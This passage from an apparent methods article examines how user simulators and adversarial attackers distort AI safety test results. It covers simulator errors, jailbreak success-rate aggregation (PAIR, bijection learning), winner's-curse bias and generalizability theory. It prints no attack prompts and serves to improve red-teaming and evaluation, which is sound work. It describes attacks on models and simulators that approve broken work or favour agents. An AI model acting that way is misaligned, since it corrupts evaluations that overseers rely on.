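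The gap between simulated and real success rates also depends on which people the simulator is supposed to represent, so a single figure for "real users" can be wrong for most of the groups it covers. The target succeeded with 50.6% of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The average gap from the simulated rates was 11.7 points for the Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for the AAVE speakers. Among AAVE speakers aged 55 or over, the success rate was 33.4%, though that group had only 22 participants. Participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria had rates between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

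Simulated users also included words such as "please" or "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people. When Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind, they blamed the target alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. People more often wrote ambiguously or misunderstood the task. A test with cooperative simulated users will tend to miss failures that begin with such ambiguity or misunderstanding.

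### How a simulator departs from its role

A simulator can also fail to follow its own instructions, which testers can check without recruiting anyone. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, did this for seven simulators on 375 tasks from the τ-Bench family, with GPT-5.5 as the target throughout. A language model wrote four to eight criteria for each task from the simulator's private instructions, a second model reviewed them, and the first then graded the conversations. The criteria cover four kinds of error:

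- **Premature disclosure:** the simulator volunteers information before the target asks for it.
- **Goal deviation:** it abandons its goal, accepts an outcome it should have refused, or stops too early.
- **Missed information:** it withholds something the target asked for, or skips an action it was told to take.
- **Lack of grounding:** it invents facts or claims to have done things it hasn't done.

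The share of conversations with no error ranged from 59.9% to 86.4%, depending on the simulator. The target's mean reward (the share of tasks completed, averaged over four types of business) ranged from .644 with GPT-5.4-mini to .796 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Half of this 15.2-point range is due to GPT-5.4-mini, since the mean reward with the other six simulators was between .720 and .796.

Premature disclosure was the most common error, with 480 cases in 2,618 conversations, but it hardly affected the reward. Jain and Sandhu compared conversations with and without the error for the same simulator and type of business. The success rate was 4.3 points lower on average with premature disclosure, but the median difference was 3.3 points in the other direction. Goal deviation was much rarer, with 134 cases, and conversations with it had a success rate 51.5 points lower. At that rate, a simulator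 that deviated from its goal in one of every five conversations would lower the target's score by about 10 points. Some of the 51.5-point difference may be due to task difficulty, because a hard task can cause both the simulator to give up and the target to fail.

The reward is therefore a poor check on the simulator's behavior. Of the successful conversations, 24.4% contained at least one simulator error. Qwen3.6-35B had the third-highest reward but the second-lowest share of error-free conversations. In successful conversations, early disclosure also meant that the target made about one fewer tool call and asked about 0.25 fewer questions on average, which changed the test but not the score.

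In a safety test, the same errors could matter more. If the test measures whether a model notices signs of a crisis, a simulated user who announces the crisis in the first message removes the difficulty. In a test of whether a model will go along with a delusion, a user who drops the belief at the first gentle objection makes the model look safe. A simulator that says goodbye after two turns has the same effect as a two-turn limit. All of these errors make the failure rate too low. A simulator that invents symptoms, or insists on agreement more stubbornly than a person would, could make it too high.

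Scores for how human a simulator seems don't reliably detect these errors. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a simulator ten faults, including early disclosure, a changed goal, early stopping, approving broken work and favouring one agent. Two of three existing sets of metrics detected six faults and the third detected five. Their combined scores rated simulators told to approve broken work above the unmodified ones, and none of the three detected favouritism, although it changed the ranking of the agents. Zhou and colleagues propose new metrics that detect all ten faults, but they developed them to fill the gaps they had found, so a fair test would need faults chosen by someone else.

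### Do the experiments disagree?

Two further experiments seem to conflict. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 long tasks from a payments company. With Qwen3.8-27B as the target, the success rate varied only from 30.7% to 36.0% across four simulators, and the paper concluded that the results were relatively robust to the choice of simulator.

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that watch what someone does on a phone and offer help. The simulated user can accept or reject each offer, and the assistant may act only if the user accepts. The study ran four targets with three simulators on 50 scenarios, four times each.

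| Target | Simulator: GPT-5-mini | Simulator: Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Simulator: Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45.5% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5 | 37.0% | 25.0% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 26.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.0% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| Average | 34.4% | 22.6% | 32.3% |
| Highest minus lowest | 25.5 | 12.5 | 33.0 |

Both the level and the spread of the results depend on the simulator. As the simulated user, Claude was strict, accepting between 24% and 50% of a target's offers, and the three stronger targets were impossible to tell apart. Nathani and colleagues write that the order of the targets is the same with all three simulators. That is nearly true of the acceptance rates but not of the success rates. As a target, Claude has a success rate 10.5 points above Gemini's when GPT-5-mini plays the user and 8.0 points below it when Qwen does. This 18.5-point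 shift is more than four times its standard error of about 4.3. It is one of the larger shifts among 18 possible ones, but it is probably too large to result from selection alone. The weakest target ranked last with all three simulators.

**Sample size.** Even identical simulators would produce somewhat different rates, and the gap between the highest and lowest rate grows with the number of simulators. The last column below estimates the average gap that chance alone would produce.

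| Experiment | Simulators | Tasks × runs | Observed gap | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seshadri and colleagues | 4 | 115 × 3 | 8.9 points | about 3 |
| Jain and Sandhu | 7 | 375 × 1 | 15.2 points | at most 6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 4 | 50 × 3 | 5.3 points | 6 to 8 |
| Nathani and colleagues (average of four targets) | 3 | 50 × 4 | 11.8 points | about 2 |

On the payments tasks with the default simulator, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 32.7% of runs, but it succeeded in all three runs on only 10% of tasks. These two published figures imply that many tasks had mixed results, which puts the standard error of each simulator's rate between 2.7 and 3.9 points. The observed gap of 5.3 points is no larger than four copies of the same simulator would typically produce. The experiment therefore found no evidence of a simulator effect, but it could easily have missed one. If the true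 standard deviation between simulators were nearly 4 points, as in *Lost in Simulation*, a gap this small would still occur about one time in ten. Fifty tasks are too few to support the conclusion "relatively robust".

Sample size therefore removes most of the apparent conflict. It doesn't explain why the other three gaps differ from each other.

**Tasks.** In Jain and Sandhu's experiment, the gaps differed by type of business, even though the seven simulators and the target stayed the same.

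| Type of business | Tasks | Success rates | Gap | Gap expected from independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 114 | 58.8–88.6% | 29.8 points | 11 |
| Airline | 50 | 64.0–92.0% | 28.0 points | 14 |
| Telecom | 114 | 83.3–96.5% | 13.2 points | 7 |
| Banking | 97 | 41.2–45.8% | 4.6 points | 14 |

Jain and Sandhu set banking aside because its rewards are uniformly low, but the narrow gap between simulators can't be a floor effect, since a rate near 44% could rise or fall substantially. The gap is much narrower than independent runs would give, so most banking tasks must have had the same outcome whichever simulator played the customer. One plausible reason is that these tasks depend on finding the right rule in a large collection of documents, and the customer can't help with that.

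Another result from Zhao and colleagues counts against applying the same explanation to the payments tasks, even though these also involve a large collection of documents (789). With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the target, giving it all the customer's information in the opening request, with no simulator, raised the success rate from 43.3% to 70.0%. Supplying the relevant documents raised it only to 50.0%. What the customer says, and when, clearly matters on these tasks. If the four simulators did have similar effects, it may be because they all followed detailed rules on when to answer and when to act. The researchers had already revised those rules after finding that the simulator broke them on 4 of 50 tasks.

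The 27-point increase also shows that the small effect of early disclosure in Jain and Sandhu's data doesn't generalise. Revealing every constraint at the start can remove most of the difficulty, whereas volunteering a name and phone number saves the target one question.

The tasks also differ in how much power they give the user. In the phone experiment, the target cannot act if the user says no, which probably explains why the simulator's strictness had such a large effect. Many safety tests are more like the phone experiment than a shop task, because the simulated user decides whether to press on, reveal more or drop the subject.

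All four experiments except Jain and Sandhu's clearly used fixed programs to decide success. These three include the smallest gap and one of the largest, so randomness in the judge is unlikely to explain the gaps. A faulty program remains possible. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found that τ-Bench's scoring function loads the correct solution into the database and leaves it there. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own software, because it doesn't read the database again afterwards. Chen's separate software scored each conversation later, which meant it compared the correct solution with itself. Correcting the error lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% over 4,320 conversations and changed which target came first. This fault pushes every score towards 100%, so it could hide differences between simulators but not create gaps like those in the retail tasks.

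The experiments suggest that changing the simulator often moves a success rate by 5 to 15 points, and by more where the user has more control over the outcome.

### ImpactBench and tests of harm to users

Safety tests on mental health, dependence or flattery need a simulated user because the harm develops over a conversation. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten targets. Each conversation had up to six turns and tested one of 809 behaviours, and each behaviour was tested with both a teenage and an adult user. The targets showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for one, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of those that tested for harm.

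Claude Sonnet 5 played every user, with a hidden goal of making the target fail and instructions to change tactics if the target deflected. This puts it between a user simulator and an attacker. Ten internal experts rated 81.4% of a sample of conversations as somewhat or very realistic, and 70.9% as putting significant or extreme pressure on the target. A failure rate of 46.9% for harmful behaviour therefore applies to conversations with unusually persistent users.

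The researchers compared how realistic six models were as simulated users before choosing Sonnet 5. Five experts rated ten conversations from each model without knowing which model had written them. The comparison didn't measure whether the other five models would have found more or fewer failures, and the faults that Zhou and colleagues planted show that a simulated user can sound natural and still be a bad test.

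Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested changes to the simulator's instructions on 12 behaviours and 48 scenarios, with three targets and three repetitions. The failure rate was 35.9% without the hidden goal and related guidance and 39.8% with them. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.7 to 12.0 points, so the guidance could have had no effect or a large one. Adding typing errors and casual punctuation changed the rate by −1.2 points (interval −4.2 to 1.4), which rules out a large effect on this sample.

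They also measured how consistent the simulated users were across repeated conversations. Each scenario includes "anchors", objectives that the simulator must pursue at particular turns, such as contesting the target's last reply. Repeated conversations differed in whether they covered the scenario's objectives 6.1% of the time with anchors and 18.9% without them. Anchors therefore make the conversations more alike, which should reduce the variance between runs. But two conversations can cover the same objectives and end differently, so 6.1% is not the rate at which verdicts would change in a rerun.

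The published 95% interval for the 53.1% figure is 50.4% to 55.6%. It accounts for the choice of behaviours to test but treats the saved conversations as fixed. If the standard deviation between simulators were 4 points here too, including the choice of simulator would widen the interval from 2.6 points either way to about 8. The 4-point figure comes from a shopping test and may be far off for conversations about self-harm. Slater and colleagues' sycophancy scores shifted with the auditor's material, but that comparison used the same auditor model throughout and involved no ordinary user. Neither experiment shows how much a failure rate for delusions or mental-health crises would change if another model played the user.

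### Averaging over several simulators

Running the test with several simulators and averaging the results is an obvious remedy, and it works for part of the error. Suppose testers use $K$ independently chosen simulators with enough runs to make $\varepsilon$ negligible. If $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation between simulators, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the average is

$$\sqrt{B^2 + \frac{\sigma_D^2}{K}}.$$

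The second term shrinks as testers add simulators, but the first stays the same. The results below use $\sigma_D = 4$ points and a shared error of $B = 6$ points.

| Simulators | Standard error | Typical distance from the real-user rate | Chance that the 95% interval contains the real-user rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points | 7.2 points | 68% |
| 4 | 2.0 points | 6.3 points | 15% |
| 16 | 1.0 point | 6.1 points | under 0.1% |

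Using 16 simulators instead of one costs 16 times as much and brings the estimate only about a point closer to the truth. The interval shrinks to a quarter of its width but is still centered on the wrong value, so agreement between simulators is not evidence that they represent people well.

The candidate simulators are likely to share an error because companies train most of these models to be helpful, articulate and polite, and someone in distress may be none of these. Two models from the same company may also share errors that others don't have. Jain and Sandhu's seven simulators include two Gemma models and two small GPT models, so they probably provide less independent information than seven unrelated ones. The size of $B$ is harder to establish. Seshadri and colleagues compared people with one simulator, GPT-4o, so their 15-point average gap mixes errors that all simulators share with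 errors specific to that model. Running all four simulators and the human participants on the same 18 tasks would separate the two kinds of error.

Better instructions can reduce a shared error. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite, the gap shrank for the groups it had represented worst. Testers need human data to know whether such a change has helped. With 200 human conversations from different people and a rate near 45%, the standard error of the human rate is about 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect a shared error of 10 points but not one of 3. The participants must also resemble the intended users, since a correction based on one dialect group could be wrong for another.

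This kind of calibration is difficult for the most serious harms. For example, testers can't reasonably ask people in a suicidal crisis to talk to a model that may respond badly. They could compare simulated opening messages with those from real conversations, where users have consented. Later messages are harder to check, because each one answers a particular model's reply and nobody knows what the same person would have written to a different model.

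## Average attacker, named attacker or strongest attacker

A test with simulated users is meant to estimate the failure rate that real users would produce, but a test with attackers has no such obvious purpose. Testers who use several attackers could report the failure rate for one of them, the average or the highest, and each measures something different. In the table, $p_a$ is the failure rate that attacker $a$ would produce against a target over infinitely many runs at a fixed budget.

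| Quantity | Question it answers | What its uncertainty must include |
|---|---|---|
| Rate under a named attacker, $p_a$ | How often does the target fail against this attacker? | The choice of items and chance between runs |
| Mean over a population, $\mathbb{E}[p_a]$ | How often does it fail against an attacker drawn from this population? | Items, runs and the choice of attackers |
| Rate under the strongest attacker, $\max_a p_a$ | How often does it fail against the best attacker in this set? | Items, runs and mistakes in picking the strongest attacker |

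A named attacker is enough for a company that wants to know whether an update made its model more or less robust to that attacker. The mean across attackers suits claims about attackers in general, but it requires deciding which attackers to include and how to weight them. The result for the strongest attacker tested suits a product whose opponents can choose their tools.

The main experiment in *Adaptive Adversaries* illustrates all three, with 105 battles for each pair of models.

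| Target | Attacker: Opus 4.6 | Attacker: GPT-5.4 | Attacker: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 2.9% | 6.7% | 7.9% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.2% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 9.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.0% | 6.7% | 22.9% | 16.8% | 22.9% |

The GPT-5.4 and Gemini targets are tied when GPT-5.4 is the named attacker but 16 points apart when Gemini is. The published 95% interval for the Opus target's mean, 5.4% to 11.5%, treats the three attackers as fixed. If they are treated as a sample from a larger population, a standard interval based on the variation between them runs from 0% to about 22%, even before accounting for the choice of scenarios. Three attackers are far too few to support a precise claim about attackers in general.

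### The case for the strongest attacker

Panfilov and colleagues measure each target's vulnerability by the highest success rate against it, because one strong attacker is enough to breach an application. The mean can hide such an attacker. If nine attackers succeed against a target 25% of the time and a tenth succeeds 75% of the time, the mean is 30%, the same as for a target against which all ten succeed 30% of the time. The first target is much less safe, because people who want to misuse a model can copy whatever works. Testers can also lower the mean by adding attackers that rarely succeed, but adding attackers never lowers the maximum.

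These are good reasons not to rely on the mean alone. But the maximum depends on how many attackers the testers tried. If the attackers' true rates have density $f$ and distribution function $F$, the highest of $n$ independent draws has distribution function $F^n$. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018), which deals with the best of several training runs, gives its expected value as

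$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \int x\, n f(x)\, F(x)^{n-1}\, dx.$$

Suppose that attackers' true rates are normally distributed with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected maximum is then 38.5% for three attackers, 45.4% for ten and about 55% for a hundred. Two companies with equally robust models could report 38.5% and 45.4% just because the first tried three attackers and the second tried ten, and the first would look safer despite testing less.

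More runs per attacker would not remove this difference, because all these figures are true rates. "The strongest attacker" has no definite value until the testers specify the set, which could be a published list of attackers. If two studies used different numbers of attackers from similar populations, they can compare the expected maximum for a number that both reached. With $N$ measured rates in ascending order, $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(N)}$, the average maximum over all subsets of $k$ attackers is

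$$\sum_{i=k}^{N} x_{(i)} \binom{i-1}{k-1}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}.$$

For the Gemini target above, this formula gives 16.8% for one attacker, 22.2% for two and 22.9% for three. A similar formula in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) gives 20.4% for two, because it allows the same attacker to be drawn twice. Allowing repeats changes the result little when there are 50 attackers to draw from, but considerably when there are three.

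A high percentile of the attackers' rates is another option. In the normal example, the 90th percentile is 42.8% no matter how many attackers the testers try. Estimating it well still takes many attackers, because on average only one in ten exceeds it.

### Picking the luckiest attacker

Even with a fixed list of attackers, the highest measured rate tends to overstate the highest true rate. Suppose five attackers all have a true rate of 30% and testers measure each one on 100 independent runs. Each measured rate has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the expected value of the largest is about 35%, which is five points above the true rate purely by chance.

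van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that the largest of several unbiased estimates is, on average, higher than the largest true mean, unless the best options are certain to come out on top. Differences in strength and luck usually occur together. If testers draw ten attackers from the normal population above and give each one 100 runs, the highest observed rate averages about 47%. The true rate of the attacker that achieved it averages about 44%, and the true rate of the strongest of the ten averages 45.4%.

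One remedy is to use one set of runs to pick the strongest attacker and another to measure its rate. Van Hasselt shows that this never overestimates the true maximum on average but can underestimate it, because the testers sometimes pick the wrong attacker. The underestimate can be larger than the original overestimate. For example, if two attackers have true rates of 30% and 40% and each gets 100 runs, the higher observed rate overestimates 40% by an average of only 0.2 points. Using half the runs to choose and half to measure underestimates it by an average of 1.5 points.

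Researchers who want to avoid exaggerating an algorithm's performance may prefer an underestimate, but in a safety test an underestimate makes the target look safer than it is. Splitting the runs is therefore most attractive when the attackers have similar rates, because choosing the wrong one then lowers the estimate only slightly. Using all the existing runs to choose the attacker, and new runs to estimate its rate, makes a wrong choice less likely.

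Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the same bias for the top models on public leaderboards. They repeatedly draw a smaller sample of $m$ of the $N$ tasks, with replacement, rank the models again, and record how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on all the tasks. Their estimate of the bias is the average excess multiplied by $\sqrt{m/N}$. Across 14 benchmarks, it ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. When they chose the top model on half the tasks and checked its score on the other half, correcting for the bias reduced the average error from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

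Safety testers could apply the method to a table of results with attackers in place of models and items in place of tasks. It resamples whole items, so it accounts for an easy set of items raising every attacker's rate at once. It assumes that the items are independent draws, which a hand-picked list of harmful goals may not be. The corrected figure estimates the true rate of the attacker that scored highest, which may not be the strongest one. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise found a consistent upward bias when testers tune a model's set-up and report the winning set-up's own score, so the problem also arises if testers try several sets of instructions for one attacker and keep the best.

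### The union of all attackers' successes

Someone who wants a harmful answer can try several attackers and needs only one to succeed. The union rate counts an item as a failure if any attacker succeeded on it, so it is at least as high as the strongest single attacker's success rate.

The attackers' separate success rates don't determine the union, which is the share of items on which at least one attacker succeeds. If three attackers each succeed on 30% of items, the union is 30% if they succeed on the same items and 90% if their successes never overlap. If every attacker had an independent 30% chance on every item, the expected union would be about 66%. Nguyen and colleagues' caution about requests of different difficulty also applies here. To calculate the union, testers need to record which attacker succeeded on which item.

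*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) compared these measures for 11 attack methods against models that accept images. With a guard model screening the requests, the best single method reached only 53% to 73% of the union rate. The union rate was 3.3 times the mean rate per method with no defence, and up to 6.8 times with the defences on. If a defence blocks most methods but leaves a few effective, the mean can therefore make it look much stronger than it is against an attacker who tries them all.

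*Adaptive Adversaries* reports the union of successes across attacker models. For each target, the researchers counted the distinct attack texts that produced a failure. Three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many as the best one alone. The last two columns below instead show how many of the 21 scenarios had at least one success.

| Target | Inputs: best attacker | Inputs: all three | Scenarios: best attacker | Scenarios: all three |
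|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 25 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 30 | 8 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 53 | 9 | 12 |

The count of distinct successful inputs is weak evidence that the attackers complement each other. Together, the three attackers had 315 battles against each target, three times as many as the best attacker alone. They wrote a new text each time and no two successful texts were identical, so the count is the total number of successes. If the best attacker had fought all 315 battles at the same success rate, it would have found about 45, 48 and 72 distinct inputs, more than the three attackers found together.

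The scenario count is closer to what a safety team would want to know, and the gain on that measure is smaller. Against the Opus target, the other two attackers added no scenarios. Against Gemini, they added three that the Opus attacker had missed, but the Opus attacker had only five battles on each. In another experiment, it won 10 of 15 battles against Gemini on one of those three scenarios. To learn whether different attackers find different weaknesses, testers should compare the union with the best attacker's results at the same total budget.

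### When two success rates can be compared

Papers use "attack success rate" for the mean, the maximum and the union. Chouldechova, Cooper and their colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons between such rates are therefore meaningless. In their view, a comparison is sound if both the quantities that the rates estimate are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate is a valid estimate of its quantity (measurement validity).

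They define the quantity through a threat model with three parts, $(s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$. The criterion $s$ determines what counts as a failure, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of harmful goals, and $\mathcal{C}$ lists the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. An attack method also needs a system $L_0$ on which to develop its attacks, which can be the target $L$ or another system. If $L_0 = L$, the rate measures the success of direct attacks. Otherwise it measures transfer, as in the replays of attacks developed against another target. These are different quantities even when the attacker and the items are the same.

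The last step is to combine the results. The original definitions concern sets of rewritten prompts, but they work equally well for a set $A$ of attackers. If $s(a,x)$ is 1 when attacker $a$ succeeds on item $x$ and 0 otherwise, and the test has $n$ items, three of the definitions become:

- the best single attacker: $\max_{a \in A} P_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[s(a,x)=1]$
- the union: $P_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[\max_{a \in A} s(a,x)=1]$
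- the best attacker chosen on the test items themselves: $\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a \in A} \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(a,x_i)\big]$

The last of these includes the winner's luck, so it is at least as high as the first. All three generally increase with the number of attackers. Papers use "Top-1" for both the best single option and the union, so readers can't tell from the label alone which one is meant.

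In one comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, a new method succeeded on 89% of requests with 392 attempts at each, and an older one on 31% with a single attempt. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. The researchers also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a high temperature and without any jailbreak, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% with about 50 attempts, although with a different judge. Much of an attacker's apparent strength may therefore come from the number of attempts.

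Testing two targets with identical procedures doesn't guarantee a valid comparison, because a judge can be equally accurate on both overall but make different kinds of error. In one example, a judge that is 80% accurate on both targets measures failure rates of 60% and 46%, though the true rate for each is 50%. The judge's errors can also vary between attack methods. Taking the maximum failure rate across attackers makes this worse, since it tends to select attackers whose conversations the judge wrongly marks as failures.

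A comparison can be valid even if the procedures differ. Testers could compare each target's rate under its own strongest attacker, provided that they chose the attackers from the same set with the same budget. A single confirmed failure proves that a failure is possible, whatever the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to tests that produce rates for comparison.

### Reporting the spread over configurations

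Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose that researchers publish the success rate for every configuration of an attack that they tested, along with two summary measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is the gap between the best and the mean success rate, as a share of the best. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of prompts on which at least one configuration succeeded:

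$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}, \qquad \mathrm{UC} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{v} S(v)\right|}{|P|}.$$

Here $S(v)$ is the set of prompts on which configuration $v$ succeeded, and $P$ is the set of all prompts. A VSM of 0 means every configuration did equally well. The researchers tested two attack methods on 100 HarmBench prompts. PAIR uses an attacker model that revises its message after each reply, and they ran it with three sets of instructions and limits of one, two and three rounds. Bijection learning has two numerical settings, and they tried 36 combinations of them.

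| Method and target | Configurations | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | UC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral 7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal accept that the best rate is meaningful because it shows what the strongest tested configuration can do, but they object that it doesn't show how typical that configuration is or how many other prompts are vulnerable. The bijection results on Llama support this objection, since a reader who saw only the 17% would not guess that 43 of the 100 prompts had failed at least once.

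The VSM is harder to interpret because it depends on which configurations the researchers include. PAIR's VSM on Mistral is 0.425, mostly because it averages over different round limits. When every configuration uses three rounds, the mean is 59% and the VSM drops to 0.145. A serious attacker would not choose a shorter limit, because it reduces the attack budget. Adding useless configurations raises the VSM without changing the threat, just as adding weak attackers lowers the mean.

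UC has the same weakness as the union over attackers. Maple and colleagues conclude that PAIR's three sets of instructions succeed on different prompts. On Mistral, with three rounds, the sets had success rates of 53%, 55% and 69%, and at least one set succeeded on 88% of prompts. If successes were independent and all prompts were equally difficult, that figure would be 93%, so the overlap is only slightly greater than chance. This could be because each set suits different prompts, or because most runs succeed or fail by chance. In the second case, three runs with the best instructions would succeed at least once on about 97% of prompts. The experiment ran each configuration only once per prompt, so it can't distinguish the two explanations.

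Repeating the best configuration as many times as there are configurations would provide the missing comparison. Publishing the result for each prompt and configuration would also let readers recalculate the mean, maximum and union for the configurations that matter to them. A similar table with a column for each attacker would let a buyer leave out attackers that nobody would realistically use.

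## Treating the attacker as a random facet

If a claim is about attackers in general, its standard error has to include the variation due to the choice of attackers. The binomial formula and standard errors clustered by item both leave this out. Researchers in educational testing used generalizability theory to solve a similar problem for essay questions and the people who mark them, and the method applies to attackers with little change.

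### Fixed and random facets

Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out generalizability theory in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Brennan (2025) calls that book the definitive treatment in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, first published in 1992. His 2001 book also covers the theory at length. Classical test theory uses a single error term for everything that separates a person's score from their true score, while generalizability theory divides that error among facets, which are the sets of conditions that could have been different.

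In Brennan's main example, people write essays on several prompts and several raters mark them. The people are what the test measures, and the prompts and raters are its two facets. He invents a variance component for each source of variation in a single mark:

| Source | Variance component |
|---|---|
| Differences between people | 0.25 |
| Some prompts are harder than others | 0.06 |
| Some raters are stricter than others | 0.02 |
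| People do relatively better on different prompts | 0.15 |
| Raters rank people differently | 0.04 |
| Some raters are stricter on particular prompts | 0.00 |
| Everything else | 0.12 |

If each person writes on three prompts and two raters mark every essay, the error variance of a person's average mark is 0.12, which gives a standard error of 0.35. This assumes that another sitting of the test would use new prompts and new raters, so both facets are random. If a second examiner plans to use the same three prompts every time and change only the raters, the prompts are a fixed facet and the error variance drops to 0.05. The marks are the same in both cases, but the second examiner can't say how people would do on other prompts.

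Whether a facet is fixed or random depends on the claim and can't be determined from the data. Brennan notes that at least one facet has to be random. If every facet were fixed, the error would be zero by definition, and no test has zero error.

Experimental psychologists reached a similar conclusion about the words and pictures they show to participants. Their usual analysis treats the participants as a sample but the stimuli as fixed. Wolsiefer, citing a 1973 paper by Clark, explains that the results then generalise to other participants only if those participants see exactly the same stimuli. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny found substantial biases in analyses that ignore variation across either participants or stimuli.

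More participants don't make up for having few stimuli. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2016), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, cite a field in which the average study had 80 participants and only 12 stimuli. By their formulas, if stimuli account for 30% of the variance, a study has only about a 20% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between two sets of four stimuli, even with unlimited participants. Safety testers who run one attacker thousands of times have the same problem.

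### The error of one target's failure rate

Suppose that testers run each of $n_a$ attackers on each of $n_i$ items, $n_r$ times, against one target. Attackers and items are then crossed, which means that every attacker faces every item. The result $Y_{air}$ is 1 if attacker $a$ produces a failure on item $i$ in run $r$, and 0 otherwise:

$$Y_{air} = \mu + \alpha_a + \beta_i + (\alpha\beta)_{ai} + e_{air}.$$

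Here $\mu$ is the mean failure rate over all the attackers and items that the claim covers. Each of the other four terms has a mean of zero, and its variance is a variance component. The values below are illustrative and assume a target with a 30% failure rate.

| Component | What varies | Value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V(a)$ | Attackers' long-run failure rates, averaged over items | 0.010 | 10 points |
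| $V(i)$ | Items' long-run failure rates, averaged over attackers | 0.060 | 24 points |
| $V(ai)$ | How much better or worse an attacker does on a particular item than the two averages predict | 0.030 | 17 points |
| $V(e)$ | Results of repeated runs with the same attacker and item | 0.110 | 33 points |

The components add up to 0.210, which is $0.3 \times 0.7$, the binomial variance of a single run. The binomial formula therefore gives the right total variance for one run, but dividing all of that variance by the number of runs is wrong.

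The measured failure rate is the average of all $n_a n_i n_r$ results. Attacker $a$'s effect $\alpha_a$ is the same in all $n_i n_r$ of its runs, so the overall average contains only $n_a$ different values of $\alpha$, and the average of $n_a$ independent values has variance $V(a)/n_a$. In the same way, there are $n_i$ values of $\beta$, one value of $(\alpha\beta)$ for each of the $n_a n_i$ pairs, and a new value of $e$ for every run. The error variance is therefore

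$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{V(a)}{n_a} + \frac{V(i)}{n_i} + \frac{V(ai)}{n_a n_i} + \frac{V(e)}{n_a n_i n_r}.$$

More runs reduce only the last term, and more items reduce every term except the first. If the testers happened to pick an unusually strong attacker, more runs will not average out its extra strength.

The table compares two ways of spending 500 conversations on 100 items.

| Term | One attacker, five runs per item | Five attackers, one run per item |
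|---|---|---|
| $V(a)/n_a$ | 0.01000 | 0.00200 |
| $V(i)/n_i$ | 0.00060 | 0.00060 |
| $V(ai)/(n_a n_i)$ | 0.00030 | 0.00006 |
| $V(e)/(n_a n_i n_r)$ | 0.00022 | 0.00022 |
| Total | 0.01112 | 0.00288 |
| Standard error | 10.5 points | 5.4 points |

The binomial formula gives a standard error of 2.0 points for both tests, which would be right if each of the 500 conversations had its own attacker and its own item. With one attacker, unlimited runs would reduce the standard error only from 10.5 to 10.4 points, and using unlimited items as well would reduce it only to 10.0.

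These standard errors apply to claims about other attackers and other items. For narrower claims, the terms for the fixed facets drop out, as they did for Brennan's second examiner.

| What a repetition of the test would change | One attacker, five runs | Five attackers, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chance variation between runs | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| The items as well | 3.3 points | 3.0 points |
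| The attackers as well, but not the items | 10.3 points | 4.8 points |
| The attackers and the items as well | 10.5 points | 5.4 points |

The same 500 conversations can thus have a standard error of 1.5 or 10.5 points, depending on which facets the analysis treats as random. Readers cannot interpret a standard error unless the report names those facets.

### Tests with a single attacker

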